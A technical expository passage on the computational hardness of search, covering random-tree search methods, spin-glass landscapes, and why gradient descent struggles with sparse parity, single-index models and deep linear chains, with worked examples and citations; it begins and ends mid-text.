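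These trees usually have many routes to the target depth. If a tree has only one right leaf and its wrong branches all continue to full depth, backtracking can't rule out any of them early. If wrong branches stay open for L levels and then all fail, the searcher may have to examine about bᴸ nodes for each mistake, a number that grows exponentially with L.

### A population of searchers

Some searches cannot undo a choice but can copy a position. For these, Aldous and Vazirani proposed "Go with the winners" in 1994. As Saha describes it in *Go With the Winners*, B searchers start at the root, and at each stage every searcher moves down one level at random. Those that land on dead ends are then spread evenly over the positions of the others. The process repeats until every searcher is at a dead end.

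In a tree where every node has two branches, one leading on and the other a dead end, a lone searcher choosing at random reaches depth 60 with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, so restarting would take about 10¹⁸ runs. In a group of 20, about half hit dead ends at each level and rejoin the survivors. The group fails only if all 20 choose the dead end at the same level, and the chance of that is about one in a million at any given level. Over 60 levels the risk is less than one in 17,000, and the whole search takes 1,200 moves. Backtracking would take about 90 moves on this tree, so the group helps only if backtracking is impossible or the searchers can work in parallel.

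On other trees, the survivors at a given level may have very unequal chances of getting deeper. Aldous and Vazirani measured this imbalance with a number κ. For searchers that reach level i by moving independently, call each one's chance of going on to reach a deeper level j its prospect. Then κ is the largest value, over all pairs of levels, of the average squared prospect divided by the square of the average prospect. If all the prospects are equal, κ = 1. If only one searcher in a thousand has a nonzero prospect, and those prospects are equal, κ = 1,000. Aldous and Vazirani showed that a group of size κ times a polynomial in d finds a deepest node with probability 1/4.

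A small κ is sufficient but not necessary. Saha constructed trees where κ grows at least as fast as 2^(d/2) and yet a group of only d searchers almost always succeeds. Enlarging the group can also lower its chance of success. In another of Saha's trees, the route to the target passes a dead end at every step, while a side branch near the root opens into a full binary tree that ends one level short of the target. A small group has a fair chance of missing the side branch and usually succeeds if it does, so its overall success rate is at least about 9%. A very large group almost certainly sends some members into the side branch, where nobody fails until the end. At each level, searchers who hit dead ends on the true route rejoin the survivors, including those in the side branch, so the whole group gradually ends up there. With about 2^(d/4) searchers, up to a polynomial factor, the chance of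 success is at most d/2^(d/8 − 1), or about one in 84,000 for d = 200.

The method is guided by what has survived so far, which is misleading on this tree. Later population methods use more information about the search space. *Substochastic Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2017) describes one that can efficiently imitate "Go with the winners" and is exponentially faster than it on some problems.

### When every leaf has a score

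Many searches have no single right answer, and the question is how good a leaf the searcher can find in reasonable time. Karp and Pearl studied this in 1983 with a binary tree in which each branch has weight 0 with probability p and weight 1 otherwise. The goal is to find a path from the root to depth d with low total weight.

The difficulty depends on the average number of free branches leaving a node, which is 2p. If it is greater than one, free paths multiply faster than they end, and some go on forever. If it is less than one, every free path eventually runs out and the searcher has to decide where to pay. McDiarmid summarises the results:

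| Share of branches that are free | Expected time to find the cheapest path |
|---|---|
| p > 1/2 | proportional to d |
| p = 1/2 | at most of order d² |
| p < 1/2 | exponential in d, even to guarantee a path within a constant factor of the cheapest |

The time in the last row is exponential because of the guarantee. To be sure that no path is much better than the one already found, the searcher has to examine every partial path that could still lead to a much better one, and the number of these grows exponentially. Finding a nearly optimal path without proving that it is nearly optimal is much easier. Karp and Pearl's method, which combines limited lookahead with some backtracking, usually does so in time proportional to d. They took its success as a sign that similar methods might help with hard problems in general. McDiarmid showed that lookahead without backtracking works equally well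 on these trees because they have no dead ends, so the model is poor evidence for the value of backtracking.

How good is the best path when p < 1/2? Any particular path is very unlikely to have an unusually high share of free branches, but there are 2ᵈ paths. The best share c is the point at which the rarity of such a path just cancels the number of paths. The equation, which Pemantle (2009), in *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree*, takes from earlier work, is

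c·ln(c/p) + (1 − c)·ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)) = ln 2.

For p = 1/4 it gives c = 0.81, so on the best path about 81% of the branches are free. Direct calculation shows how near to this a searcher can get by examining all the branches for the next few levels, moving to the best node at the bottom, and repeating:

| Levels of lookahead | Branches examined per level of progress | Free branches on the path |
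|---|---|---|
| none (random path) | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 12 | 61% |
| 10 | 205 | 67% |
| best path in the tree | – | 81% |

The first few levels of lookahead improve the result with little work, but after that each gain of a few percentage points multiplies the work. Pemantle asked how the work must grow, for any method, as the searcher comes within a small share ε of the best. The answer depends on how rare useful nodes are, where a node is useful if some path below it keeps its share of free branches at or above c − ε from the first step onwards. A good path must contain many nodes of roughly this kind, and the searcher cannot recognise one without exploring beneath it. By the 1/p rule, the work per level is roughly one over the chance that a node is useful.

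At p = 1/2 the best share is close to 100%, and a useful node needs about 1/ε free branches in a row beneath it. The chance of that is about 2ε, so the cost is of order d/ε, and halving the shortfall doubles the work. For p < 1/2 useful nodes are far rarer. Pemantle proved that any method needs at least

d × exp(C/√ε)

queries, where C is a positive constant that depends on p. If C were 1, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 would raise the factor multiplying d from about 22,000 to about 10⁴³. A form of repeated depth-first search matches this rate in one family of cases, and Pemantle conjectured that it does so for every p below 1/2.

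### Values that exist but are out of reach

On Karp and Pearl's trees, search time rises sharply only as the searcher approaches the best path. For any fixed shortfall from that path, however small, the time is proportional to d. Another random tree, the continuous random energy model, has a sharp barrier to search at a value well below that of the best leaf. Addario-Berry and Maillard located this barrier exactly in *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models* (2018).

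The continuous random energy model is a binary tree of depth d in which each branch adds a random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The value of a leaf is the sum of the amounts along its path, and the searcher looks for a leaf with a high value. The variance of the bell curve can change with depth. Let a(t) be the variance at a fraction t of the way down, scaled to average 1 over the whole tree.

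A quick searcher can look ahead j levels, move to the highest of the 2ʲ nodes there, and repeat. This takes about (d/j) × 2ʲ queries, the lock formula with b = 2, and for any fixed j it is proportional to d. The highest of K bell-curve values with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln K). Here K = 2ʲ and σ = √(a·j), so the searcher climbs about j√(2a ln 2) in j levels, or √(2a ln 2) per level. The threshold x* is the average of this climbing rate from root to leaf:

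x* = √(2 ln 2) × ∫₀¹ √a(t) dt.

Addario-Berry and Maillard proved that for any x below x*, a searcher can find a leaf of value at least x·d in time proportional to d. For any x above x*, every method needs a number of queries exponential in d.

Leaves above the threshold may still exist. Suppose the variance is 0.2 in the top half of the tree and 1.8 in the bottom half. The quick searcher climbs 0.53 per level in the top half and 1.58 in the bottom half, for an average of x* = 1.05. The highest leaf averages 1.18 per level. Its path climbs only 0.24 per level in the top half, then 2.12 in the bottom half, which is faster than the searcher can climb. With d = 100, roughly 10¹¹ of the 10¹⁵ nodes halfway down are at least as high as the one that leads to the highest leaf. Nothing in the top half distinguishes that node from the others, and the searcher cannot explore the subtrees under all 10¹¹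 nodes to find it.

Swapping the two halves leaves x* unchanged but lowers the highest leaf to 1.05 per level, so the quick searcher can now get arbitrarily close to the best value. More generally, x* equals the best value if and only if the curve of accumulated variance against depth is concave, meaning it never gets steeper. The best leaf is therefore accessible when large early choices are followed by small refinements, but it can be hard to find when the small choices come first, because the path to it looks unremarkable until late in the tree.

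The proof that nothing beats x* also uses the 1/p rule. A path that ends above x*·d must climb faster than the quick searcher's rate over at least one long stretch. The chance that any such stretch lies near a given path is exponentially small in d. Addario-Berry and Maillard let the searcher see all the values around each node it queries, and showed that even with this extra information, each new query has only that exponentially small chance of success, whatever came before.

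A searcher restricted to leaves can do as well as the quick searcher, which reads values at internal nodes, with only slightly more than d² queries. It estimates an internal node's value by averaging about d leaves chosen from different branches below it, so that the random contributions further down largely cancel. This works because every leaf's score contains information about its ancestors. On the silent lock, a wrong leaf's score contains no such information, so leaf-only search takes bᵈ queries.

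A task related to finding one high leaf is to draw leaves at random with a preference for high ones, where an "inverse temperature" sets the strength of the preference. Ho (2023), in *Sampling from the Gibbs measure of the continuous random energy model*, proved that when the accumulated variance is concave, a recursive method does this in little more than linear time at every strength. When it is not concave, the task is hard for a large class of methods once the strength exceeds a threshold.

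### From trees to continuous landscapes

These models are defined with a tree, but some continuous landscapes turn out to have one too. The examples come from spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths. A spin-glass model assigns an energy to every state of the system, and the low-energy states are the good solutions.

*From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) reviews Giorgio Parisi's theory of these models. In this theory, when three low-energy states are compared in pairs, the two smaller similarities are equal with high probability. The leaves of a tree have the same property. In a family tree, for example, two sisters are equally distant from their cousin because both are related to her through the same grandparents. Early computer experiments on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest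 tour through a set of cities, found signs of a similar hierarchy among good tours.

Subag (2018) turned this structure into a search method in *Following the ground-states of full-RSB spherical spin glasses*. In his model, a state is a point on a sphere of radius √D in D dimensions, and its energy is a polynomial in the D coordinates with random coefficients. The polynomial also defines an energy at every point inside the sphere. The search starts at the centre and takes k steps outwards, each of length √(D/k) and at right angles to the line from the centre to the current position. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step adds D/k to the squared distance from the centre, so the search reaches the sphere after k steps.

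Subag's method moves in a direction in which the landscape curves downwards most sharply. The opposite direction curves equally, so the method takes whichever of the two does not start uphill. It uses curvature because the gradient is little help in choosing a direction if the current point is already close to the lowest one at its distance from the centre, where the landscape is almost level sideways.

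How far down this leads depends on the curvature available at each distance. Let ν(s) describe how strongly the energies of two points on the sphere are correlated when the cosine of the angle between them is s, and let t be the squared distance from the centre as a fraction of D. The steepest downward curvature is then close to 2√ν″(t), where ν″ is the second derivative of ν. A step lowers the energy by about √ν″(t)·D/k, and adding up the steps gives a final energy per dimension of about

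−∫₀¹ √ν″(t) dt.

The integral has the same form as the one for x*, with curvature in place of variance. Whether the quick search reaches the best value again depends on a concavity condition. If 1/√ν″(t) is concave, the final energy is the lowest on the sphere, up to a small error. The models that meet this condition are those with "full replica symmetry breaking", where the tree of low-energy states branches at every distance from the centre.

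The search never needs to backtrack. Subag proved that, with overwhelming probability, every point inside the sphere has sufficiently good directions, numbering a fixed fraction of D. Following several of them at each step produces a tree whose leaves are all close to optimal. For a polynomial of degree m, the method takes on the order of Dᵐ operations, which is about the number of random coefficients in the problem. Shortly afterwards, as Subag notes, Montanari found a method for a well-known spin glass whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. It takes about D² operations, and its proof depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption about the model.

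Other random landscapes do not allow this. In some models whose tree has only a few levels, the lowest points on one sphere are at right angles to the lowest points on a slightly larger one, so no short step leads from the first to the second. If every term of the polynomial has the same degree m, Subag's method reaches an energy per dimension of −2√((m − 1)/m), which is about −1.63 for m = 3. Researchers have conjectured that gradient descent typically stops at the same level. For m = 2, this level is the lowest energy on the sphere, but Addario-Berry and Maillard cite indications that for m ≥ 3 there are lower points that efficient methods cannot reach.

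## When the gradient carries almost no information

The gradient of a smooth loss can be nearly useless for search, even though it exists at every point and backpropagation computes it efficiently. It can guide a search only if it depends on where the solution is. In some problems, moving the solution hardly changes the gradient, and the standard example is sparse parity.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n random bits, and k of the n positions matter. The label is "odd" if an odd number of the bits in those k positions are on, and "even" otherwise. The learner sees labelled examples but not the list of positions, and has to predict the labels of new inputs. With n = 5, k = 2 and hidden positions 2 and 4, some examples are:

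| Input | Bits 2 and 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 01010 | 1, 1 | even |
| 11001 | 1, 0 | odd |
| 10101 | 0, 0 | even |
| 00111 | 0, 1 | odd |

There are ten possible pairs of positions. Suppose the learner guesses 2 and 5 when the true pair is 2 and 4. Bit 2 counts towards both labels, so it cancels out, and the labels differ exactly when one of bits 4 and 5 is on and the other is off, which happens for half of all inputs. This half-right guess predicts the label no better than a coin toss. The same is true of a guess with both positions wrong.

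The parity labels of any two different subsets of bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position belongs to one subset but not the other, and flipping the bit there changes only one of the two labels. The flip therefore pairs each input where the labels agree with one where they disagree. If "even" counts as +1 and "odd" as −1, the average product of the two labels is zero, which means that the two parities are uncorrelated.

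A learner that can test only one subset at a time thus has a needle problem with one target among C(n, k) candidates. But a network's output can depend slightly on many subsets at once, so its gradient need not be zero.

### How little of the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Deep Learning*, considered a whole collection of M possible targets and calculated how much the gradient varies from one to another when the weights stay the same. Let h(x) be the correct label for input x, f(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. If the loss is ½(f − h)², the slope for that weight, averaged over all inputs, is

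avg[(f − h)·g] = avg[f·g] − avg[h·g].

The term avg[f·g] is the same for every target, so all the information about the target is in avg[h·g], the correlation between the label and g.

Each function can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per possible input. The parities are uncorrelated, so their arrows are at right angles to one another, and each has length 1 on a suitable scale. The correlation avg[h·g] is then the component of g along the arrow for h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these components cannot add up to more than the squared length of g, which is avg[g²]. The M targets have to share this total, so the average squared component is at most avg[g²]/M. Adding up over all the weights gives

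variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/M,

where G² is the sum of avg[g²] over the weights. The part of the gradient that depends on the target therefore has a typical size of at most G/√M:

| Hidden positions | Number of candidates, M | Target-dependent part, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 30 | 4,060 | 1.6% |
| any subset of 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 out of 100 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
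| any subset of 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of B examples, with an error of roughly G/√B. The error shrinks to the size of the signal only when B reaches about M, or somewhat less if the signal is concentrated in a few weights. The bound holds for every architecture, and a larger G increases both the noise and the signal.

Computing the gradient exactly doesn't help much when M is very large, because the gradients for different targets differ by less than the computer's rounding error. The first step is then the same for almost every target, so the second step starts from the same place and is also the same. Training follows the same path for almost every target as long as the number of steps is well short of exponential in n.

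Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities, where any subset of the n positions could be the hidden one. The networks had one hidden layer of 10n neurons, enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 it did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The subset parity learning problem*, compares the gradient to a treasure hunter's box that shows "warmer" or "colder" when a button is pressed. With probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ the box shows the correct answer, and otherwise it shows a random one. Its answers are right very slightly more than half the time, so it is useful in principle. But detecting a bias of size ε takes about 1/ε² trials, so the hunter would have to press the button about 10⁶⁰ times to learn a single direction.

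### The statistical query bound

The argument extends beyond gradients to any statistical query method, in which a learner sees noisy averages over the data instead of individual examples. Michael Kearns introduced this model in 1993. The learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average value to within a tolerance τ. A network's loss is one such average, and its gradient with respect to D weights consists of D such averages, so noisy gradient descent is a statistical query method.

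The lower bound uses Pythagoras' theorem again. If a function takes values between −1 and 1, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation greater than τ with it. For all the others, an answer of zero is within the tolerance, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and finding the hidden subset takes at least about τ² × C(n, k) queries. For fixed k and τ, that number is of order nᵏ.

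In terms of training, an average over B examples has an error of about 1/√B, so each of the D slopes in a gradient step eliminates at most about B candidates. This gives a rough rule:

steps × weights × batch size ≥ C(n, k).

For n = 100, a million weights and batches of 1,000 examples, the rule gives:

| Hidden positions, k | Candidates | Fewest examples that could identify the subset | Fewest gradient steps |
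|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 69 | 5 × 10¹¹ |

Few examples are needed because each label can halve the list of candidates. The data therefore contain enough information, and the difficulty is computational. The number of steps is a lower bound, and training may take far longer.

### Networks that learn sparse parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, measured how close actual training comes to that floor. They trained standard networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with zigzag or sine-wave responses, small Transformers (the architecture behind language models), and networks that multiply several weighted sums. The tasks had 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and each training step used fresh random examples.

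Every architecture solved every task at all the batch sizes tested, from 1 to 1,024, except the Transformers and the narrowest networks, which did so only with batches of 16 or more. A task counted as solved if, with at least one of four learning rates, at least a fifth of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs. The successful settings needed at most about 100,000 steps, and the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger exponent for larger k. On these small problems, that growth is close to the statistical query bound. The exponent increased on larger problems, so the experiments do not show that SGD stays near the bound as n grows.

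In most runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject a lucky guess as the explanation, although it would produce the same pattern. The probability that a random setting of the weights is close to a solution shrinks exponentially in n and depends little on k, so blind search over weights would have taken far longer than the networks did. Blind search would also finish within a tenth of the median time in about 7% of runs, but none of a million training runs finished much earlier than the median. Runs that started from the same weights finished at similar times even with different batches. Finally, making the network much wider eventually stopped speeding up learning, although a wider network would give a blind search more guesses at once.

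### Progress behind a flat loss

If the networks weren't guessing, they must have been using the faint signal in the gradient. Barak and colleagues show where it comes from with a single neuron that outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Let each bit be +1 or −1, let every weight start at 1, and let the loss be minus the label times the output. The slope for weight i is then minus the average of

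label × xᵢ × (1 if the sum is positive, 0 if not).

The label is the product of the k hidden bits. If position i is hidden, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it gives a product of k + 1 bits. The sign of the sum is the majority vote of the inputs, which correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The slope is therefore steeper at the hidden positions.

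For n = 5 and k = 2, the slopes are 0.19 in size at the hidden positions and 0.06 elsewhere, so a single step using the exact gradient identifies the right pair. For n = 31 and k = 4, they are about 0.0025 and 0.0003. The slopes at the hidden positions are still nine times as steep, but an average over B examples is off by about 0.7/√B, so B must be about 100,000 to bring that error down to the size of the gap. Barak and colleagues found that the hidden positions emerge in one step with a batch of about nᵏ examples. With small batches, the same accumulation is spread over many steps.

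During the flat part of training, the weights at the hidden positions grew gradually while the loss and accuracy stayed almost constant. The largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value rose steadily, and it distinguished a network that was learning from one trained on random labels.

The abrupt ending is easy to explain in one of the multiplying networks. This network divides the input into k groups of n′ bits, with one hidden position in each group, and multiplies k weighted sums, one per group. On average, only the weights at hidden positions have a non-zero slope, and the slope of each is the product of the other k − 1. If they all have the same value w, w grows at a rate of wᵏ⁻¹. With k = 4, doubling w makes it grow eight times as fast. Accuracy improves noticeably only when w reaches about √n′, which is large enough to stand out from the n′ − 1 irrelevant weights in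 its group. By then nearly all the training time has passed. Barak and colleagues proved that for k ≥ 3 the share of time remaining once the error drops below 49% is at most of order n′^(1 − k/2), which is about 1% for groups of 100 bits and k = 4, up to a constant factor.

Sparse parity is therefore not a needle-in-a-haystack problem for a network, despite the flat loss curve. The gradient reduces the computation required from exponential in n to roughly nᵏ, which is far less when k is small. This is still little better than an exhaustive search, which would have to check on the order of nᵏ subsets.

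### Finding one direction among many

The same kind of growth appears in problems with continuous inputs. Suppose each input x is a list of D random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends on x only through its component z along one hidden direction. The learner is a neuron with D weights. The function from z to the label is built into the neuron, so training only has to find the direction. Let m be the overlap, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the hidden direction. The solution is at m = 1, but a random start typically has an overlap of about 1/√D, or 0.001 for a million weights.

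Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied how long SGD takes to find the direction when it uses each example once and keeps the weights at a fixed length. The average loss depends only on m, and its shape near m = 0 determines the difficulty. They define the information exponent as the lowest power of m that appears in the loss when it is written as a series around m = 0. Three labels illustrate the definition:

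| Label | Average loss | Information exponent | Slope at m = 0.001, as a share of the slope at m = 1 | Examples needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2 − 2m | 1 | 1 | D |
| z² | 4 − 4m² | 2 | 1/1,000 | D |
| z³ − 3z | 12 − 12m³ | 3 | 1/1,000,000 | D² |

In general, an exponent s of 3 or more requires about Dˢ⁻¹ examples. This number is polynomial in D, so even a high exponent leaves the problem easier than blind search, where the chance that a random guess has a substantial overlap is exponentially small in D. Still, for D = 1,000 and s = 4, the formula gives a billion examples.

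Small changes to the label can change the exponent. A label of z³ has an exponent of 1 because z³ is correlated with z. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation, so the search loses the signal that guided it from the start.

If we ignore the noise, each step raises the overlap m by about (δ/D) × mˢ⁻¹, where δ is the step size. Doubling a small overlap therefore takes about D/(δ·mˢ⁻²) steps. When s = 2, every doubling takes equally long, and the search needs about ½ log₂ D of them. When s = 3, the first doubling takes about √D times as long as the last. The total is then around D^(s/2)/δ steps, nearly all of them spent near the starting overlap.

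Noise makes this worse by forcing smaller steps. After T steps, the random errors have moved the overlap by about δ√T/D. This stays below the starting overlap of 1/√D only if the step size δ is at most about √(D/T). Substituting that maximum into T = D^(s/2)/δ gives T = Dˢ⁻¹, the figure for exponents of 3 or more.

Ben Arous and colleagues divide training into a search phase, the long stretch before the overlap becomes substantial, and a descent phase, which is the rest. They proved that descent takes a number of examples proportional to D, whatever the exponent. For exponents of 2 or more, the share of the data used in descent therefore shrinks towards zero as D grows.

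The label z² corresponds to phase retrieval, which means recovering a signal from measurements that record magnitudes but not signs. Reversing the hidden direction leaves every label unchanged, so the loss has no term linear in m, and the exponent is 2. The number of examples needed is between D log D and D(log D)², up to constant factors. In simulations with D = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. When they started with an overlap of 0.5, 1.5 million examples were more than enough for either label, and the runs looked similar.

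### Where the hardness results stop

A learner that can look at single examples has a quick way to solve parity. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is hidden and 0 if not. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in these unknowns, with arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose n = 3 and the data contain the inputs 110 and 011, both odd, and 111, which is even. The equations are

s₁ + s₂ = 1,  s₂ + s₃ = 1,  s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

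Comparing the first equation with the last gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the hidden positions are 1 and 3. This method is Gaussian elimination. Vaintrob notes that 2n examples are enough and that the work grows roughly as n³, which is about a million operations for n = 100. He adds that a language model trained on enough mathematics might solve a parity problem this way when asked. The hardness results concern learning the parity by gradient steps on labelled examples alone.

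Gaussian elimination works only if the labels are correct. Theorists believe that if even a small share are wrong, the number of steps any method needs grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and some cryptographic schemes depend on that belief. SGD tolerates wrong labels much better, because they only weaken the averages it relies on. Barak and colleagues found that their networks could still learn when some labels were randomly flipped.

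With small batches, SGD also uses information from single examples, so the statistical query bound need not apply to it. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that SGD can learn any parity on a suitable network. Their construction, as described in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025), sets the architecture and starting weights so that training runs an arbitrary computer program, in this case Gaussian elimination. The network is impractical, but its existence contradicts the claim in Vaintrob's essay that no architecture trained by SGD can learn random parities in polynomial time. The essay's argument works for methods that use only noisy averages, and the construction is not limited to those. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that the bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent on the average loss with added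 noise, and that extending them to a particular training method requires a further proof.

One such proof depends on batch size and gradient precision. According to *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025), Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that a statistical query method can imitate SGD if the batch size times the square of the gradient's precision is at least of order log(TD/ε), where T is the number of steps, D the number of weights and ε a small allowed loss of accuracy. For a million steps, a million weights and an ε of 1%, the logarithm is about 32. If gradients are accurate only to 0.01, the batch needs about 320,000 examples, ignoring the constant factor. With a precision of 10⁻⁷, closer to normal computer arithmetic, it needs about 3 × 10¹⁵. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most real training runs, though the failures it predicts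 do occur in experiments.

More recent work tries to explain those failures without statistical queries. Another gap in the statistical query bound is that it only guarantees that each method fails on *some* parity. It doesn't explain why networks also fail on one known in advance, such as the parity of all the bits. Shoshani and Shamir proved that noisy gradient descent on an ordinary network with one hidden layer and random starting weights needs a number of steps exponential in the number of hidden positions to learn any fixed parity. This is because a neuron with random weights has an exponentially small correlation with a parity of many bits, so the gradient is negligible almost everywhere and the weights move at random.

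For 100 neurons, 2,000 input bits, a million steps and noise of standard deviation 0.1, this theorem applies only to parities of at least 1,658 bits, whereas Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw training fail on inputs of about 30 bits. The theorem also depends on the architecture. They mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

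Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, study standard SGD, with no added noise and no fixed length for the weights. The targets depend on a few hidden directions, and the networks can have any depth as long as the first layer takes weighted sums of the inputs. For a single neuron, each step adds some multiple of the current input to the weights. If the multiples were constant and the inputs were Gaussian, the weights would take a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with the hidden direction would stay around 1/√D. In training, the multiples depend on the data, but Barzilai and Shamir proved that the overlap still stays small for a long time, provided that the gradient signal is weak and the updates aren't dominated by rare, extreme gradients.

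For a broad set of networks, this gives a lower bound of about Dˢ⁻¹ examples for information exponents s of 2 or more, and D for an exponent of 1, which matches the result on the sphere up to logarithms. They also showed that a two-layer network cannot learn certain periodic functions, a continuous relative of parity, from any polynomial number of examples. But they list problems for which the statistical query bound overstates the difficulty for SGD, including estimating the average of a set of matrices. A statistical query bound is therefore a good reason to suspect that SGD will have difficulty, but not proof that it will.

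All the sample counts based on the information exponent assume that SGD uses each example once, and reusing examples can change the exponent. If the label is y = z³ − 3z, the exponent is 3, but y² correlates with z², so a learner trained on squared labels could have an exponent of 2. SGD trains on y itself, but using an example twice introduces terms in y², because the first step shifts the weights by an amount that depends on y and the second multiplies y by a slope that depends on that shift. Training that goes through its data more than once therefore may not need D² examples. For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn from far fewer than nᵏ examples by reusing them with mild weight decay. In some of these runs, the network fitted all its training examples long before it could predict new ones.

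The difficulty of learning parity also depends on the input bits being independent and fair, meaning equally likely to be on or off. Suppose instead that each bit is on only 25% of the time and three positions are hidden. The label is then odd 62.5% of the time when a hidden bit is on and 37.5% of the time when it is off, while the value of an irrelevant bit doesn't change the probability of an odd label. The learner can therefore find the hidden positions by testing each of the n bits separately instead of searching through every set of three. The gap between the two percentages halves with each additional hidden position, so a parity of 30 such bits would still be very hard to learn. Barak and colleagues cite several earlier proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs have helpful structure of this general kind, and they deliberately chose fair, independent bits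 to make the problem hard.

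## Learning in stages: how far network training resembles a tree search

Sparse parity resembles a lock that gives no feedback until nearly every dial is right. If a task also rewards partial solutions, training can proceed in stages, more like opening the worn lock that clicks after each correct digit. Several theories treat training as a staged search whose difficulty depends on how much the network has to get right between one reward and the next.

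### A chain of weights that must all work

The simplest network without intermediate rewards has k layers with one neuron in each, and every neuron just multiplies its input by a weight. The network then multiplies its input by P, the product of all k weights. If the right value of P is 1 and the loss is ½(P − 1)², the slope for any one weight is

(P − 1) × (the product of the other k − 1 weights).

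If all the weights start at 0.1, the product of the others is 0.1ᵏ⁻¹. Improving one link in the chain does almost nothing while the other links are weak. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent needs this many steps just to double the weights from 0.1 to 0.2:

| Weights in the chain | Size of each slope at the start | Steps to double the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 375 |
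| 6 | 0.00001 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁹ | 120 million |

*Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proved that this growth with k also occurs with standard random starting weights. A common choice is to draw each weight from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If that distribution is normal, the product of 50 weights is typically around 10⁻¹⁴ in size. For losses such as (P + 1)², gradient descent then almost certainly needs a number of steps exponential in k to get close to the minimum. The proof allows step sizes that grow exponentially with k, so larger steps don't solve the problem.

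Starting every weight near 1 can fail too. If the right value of the product P is −1, P has to pass through zero. All the weights shrink together at first, and by the time they reach 0.75, the product of 50 of them is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Progress almost stops until one weight becomes negative. Then the others grow again and the search finishes quickly. Shamir proved that the length of the slow phase grows exponentially with k, even though this landscape has no local minima above the lowest point.

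Wider layers can make the problem easier to avoid. Shamir replaced each weight with a 25 × 25 matrix and trained chains of two to eight matrices to reverse the sign of their input. He ran 50 trials for each setting and stopped any that passed a billion steps. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth for two of the three ways of choosing the starting weights, but not for the third, which added larger random numbers to identity matrices. Exponential growth was not particularly common in further experiments with other losses. He suggests that a matrix can usually take a route around the flat region, whereas a single number must pass through zero to change sign.

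Many deep networks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A one-neuron layer with a skip connection multiplies its input by 1 + w instead of w. With ten layers and every w at 0.1, the product of the other nine factors is 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, instead of 10⁻⁹. The chain therefore shows what can happen when parts are useless without one another, but it is a poor estimate of how long a deep network takes to train.

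### Staircases

The target itself can also break up the chain by rewarding the parts separately. Let each of n input bits be +1 or −1, and compare two labels that depend on the same three hidden bits:

y = x₁x₂x₃ and y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first is a three-bit parity, which is uncorrelated with each individual bit. The second takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 and is correlated with x₁, so a learner can find x₁ by looking at one bit at a time. Once the network responds to x₁, it can treat the inputs with x₁ = 1 separately. On those inputs the label is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, so x₂ is now correlated with the label, as x₁ was. If x₂ is also 1, the label is 2 + x₃, which reveals x₃.

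Functions built up in this way are called staircases. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network with skip connections on a ten-step staircase over 30-bit inputs, whose last term is the parity of ten bits. The network learned the whole staircase almost perfectly, but with the same settings it made no real progress on the ten-bit parity alone. They measured how strongly the network's output correlated with each term of the staircase and found that it learned the terms from shortest to longest.

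Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, worked out which functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to n. The function's terms must have an ordering in which each adds at most one new bit. For the type of training they studied, this condition is necessary, and it is sufficient except in rare cases where the coefficients balance in a special way. The three-step staircase meets the condition, but the three-bit parity does not. Linear methods, which only adjust how they combine a fixed list of features, need at least on the order of n³ examples for both functions.

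### The leap

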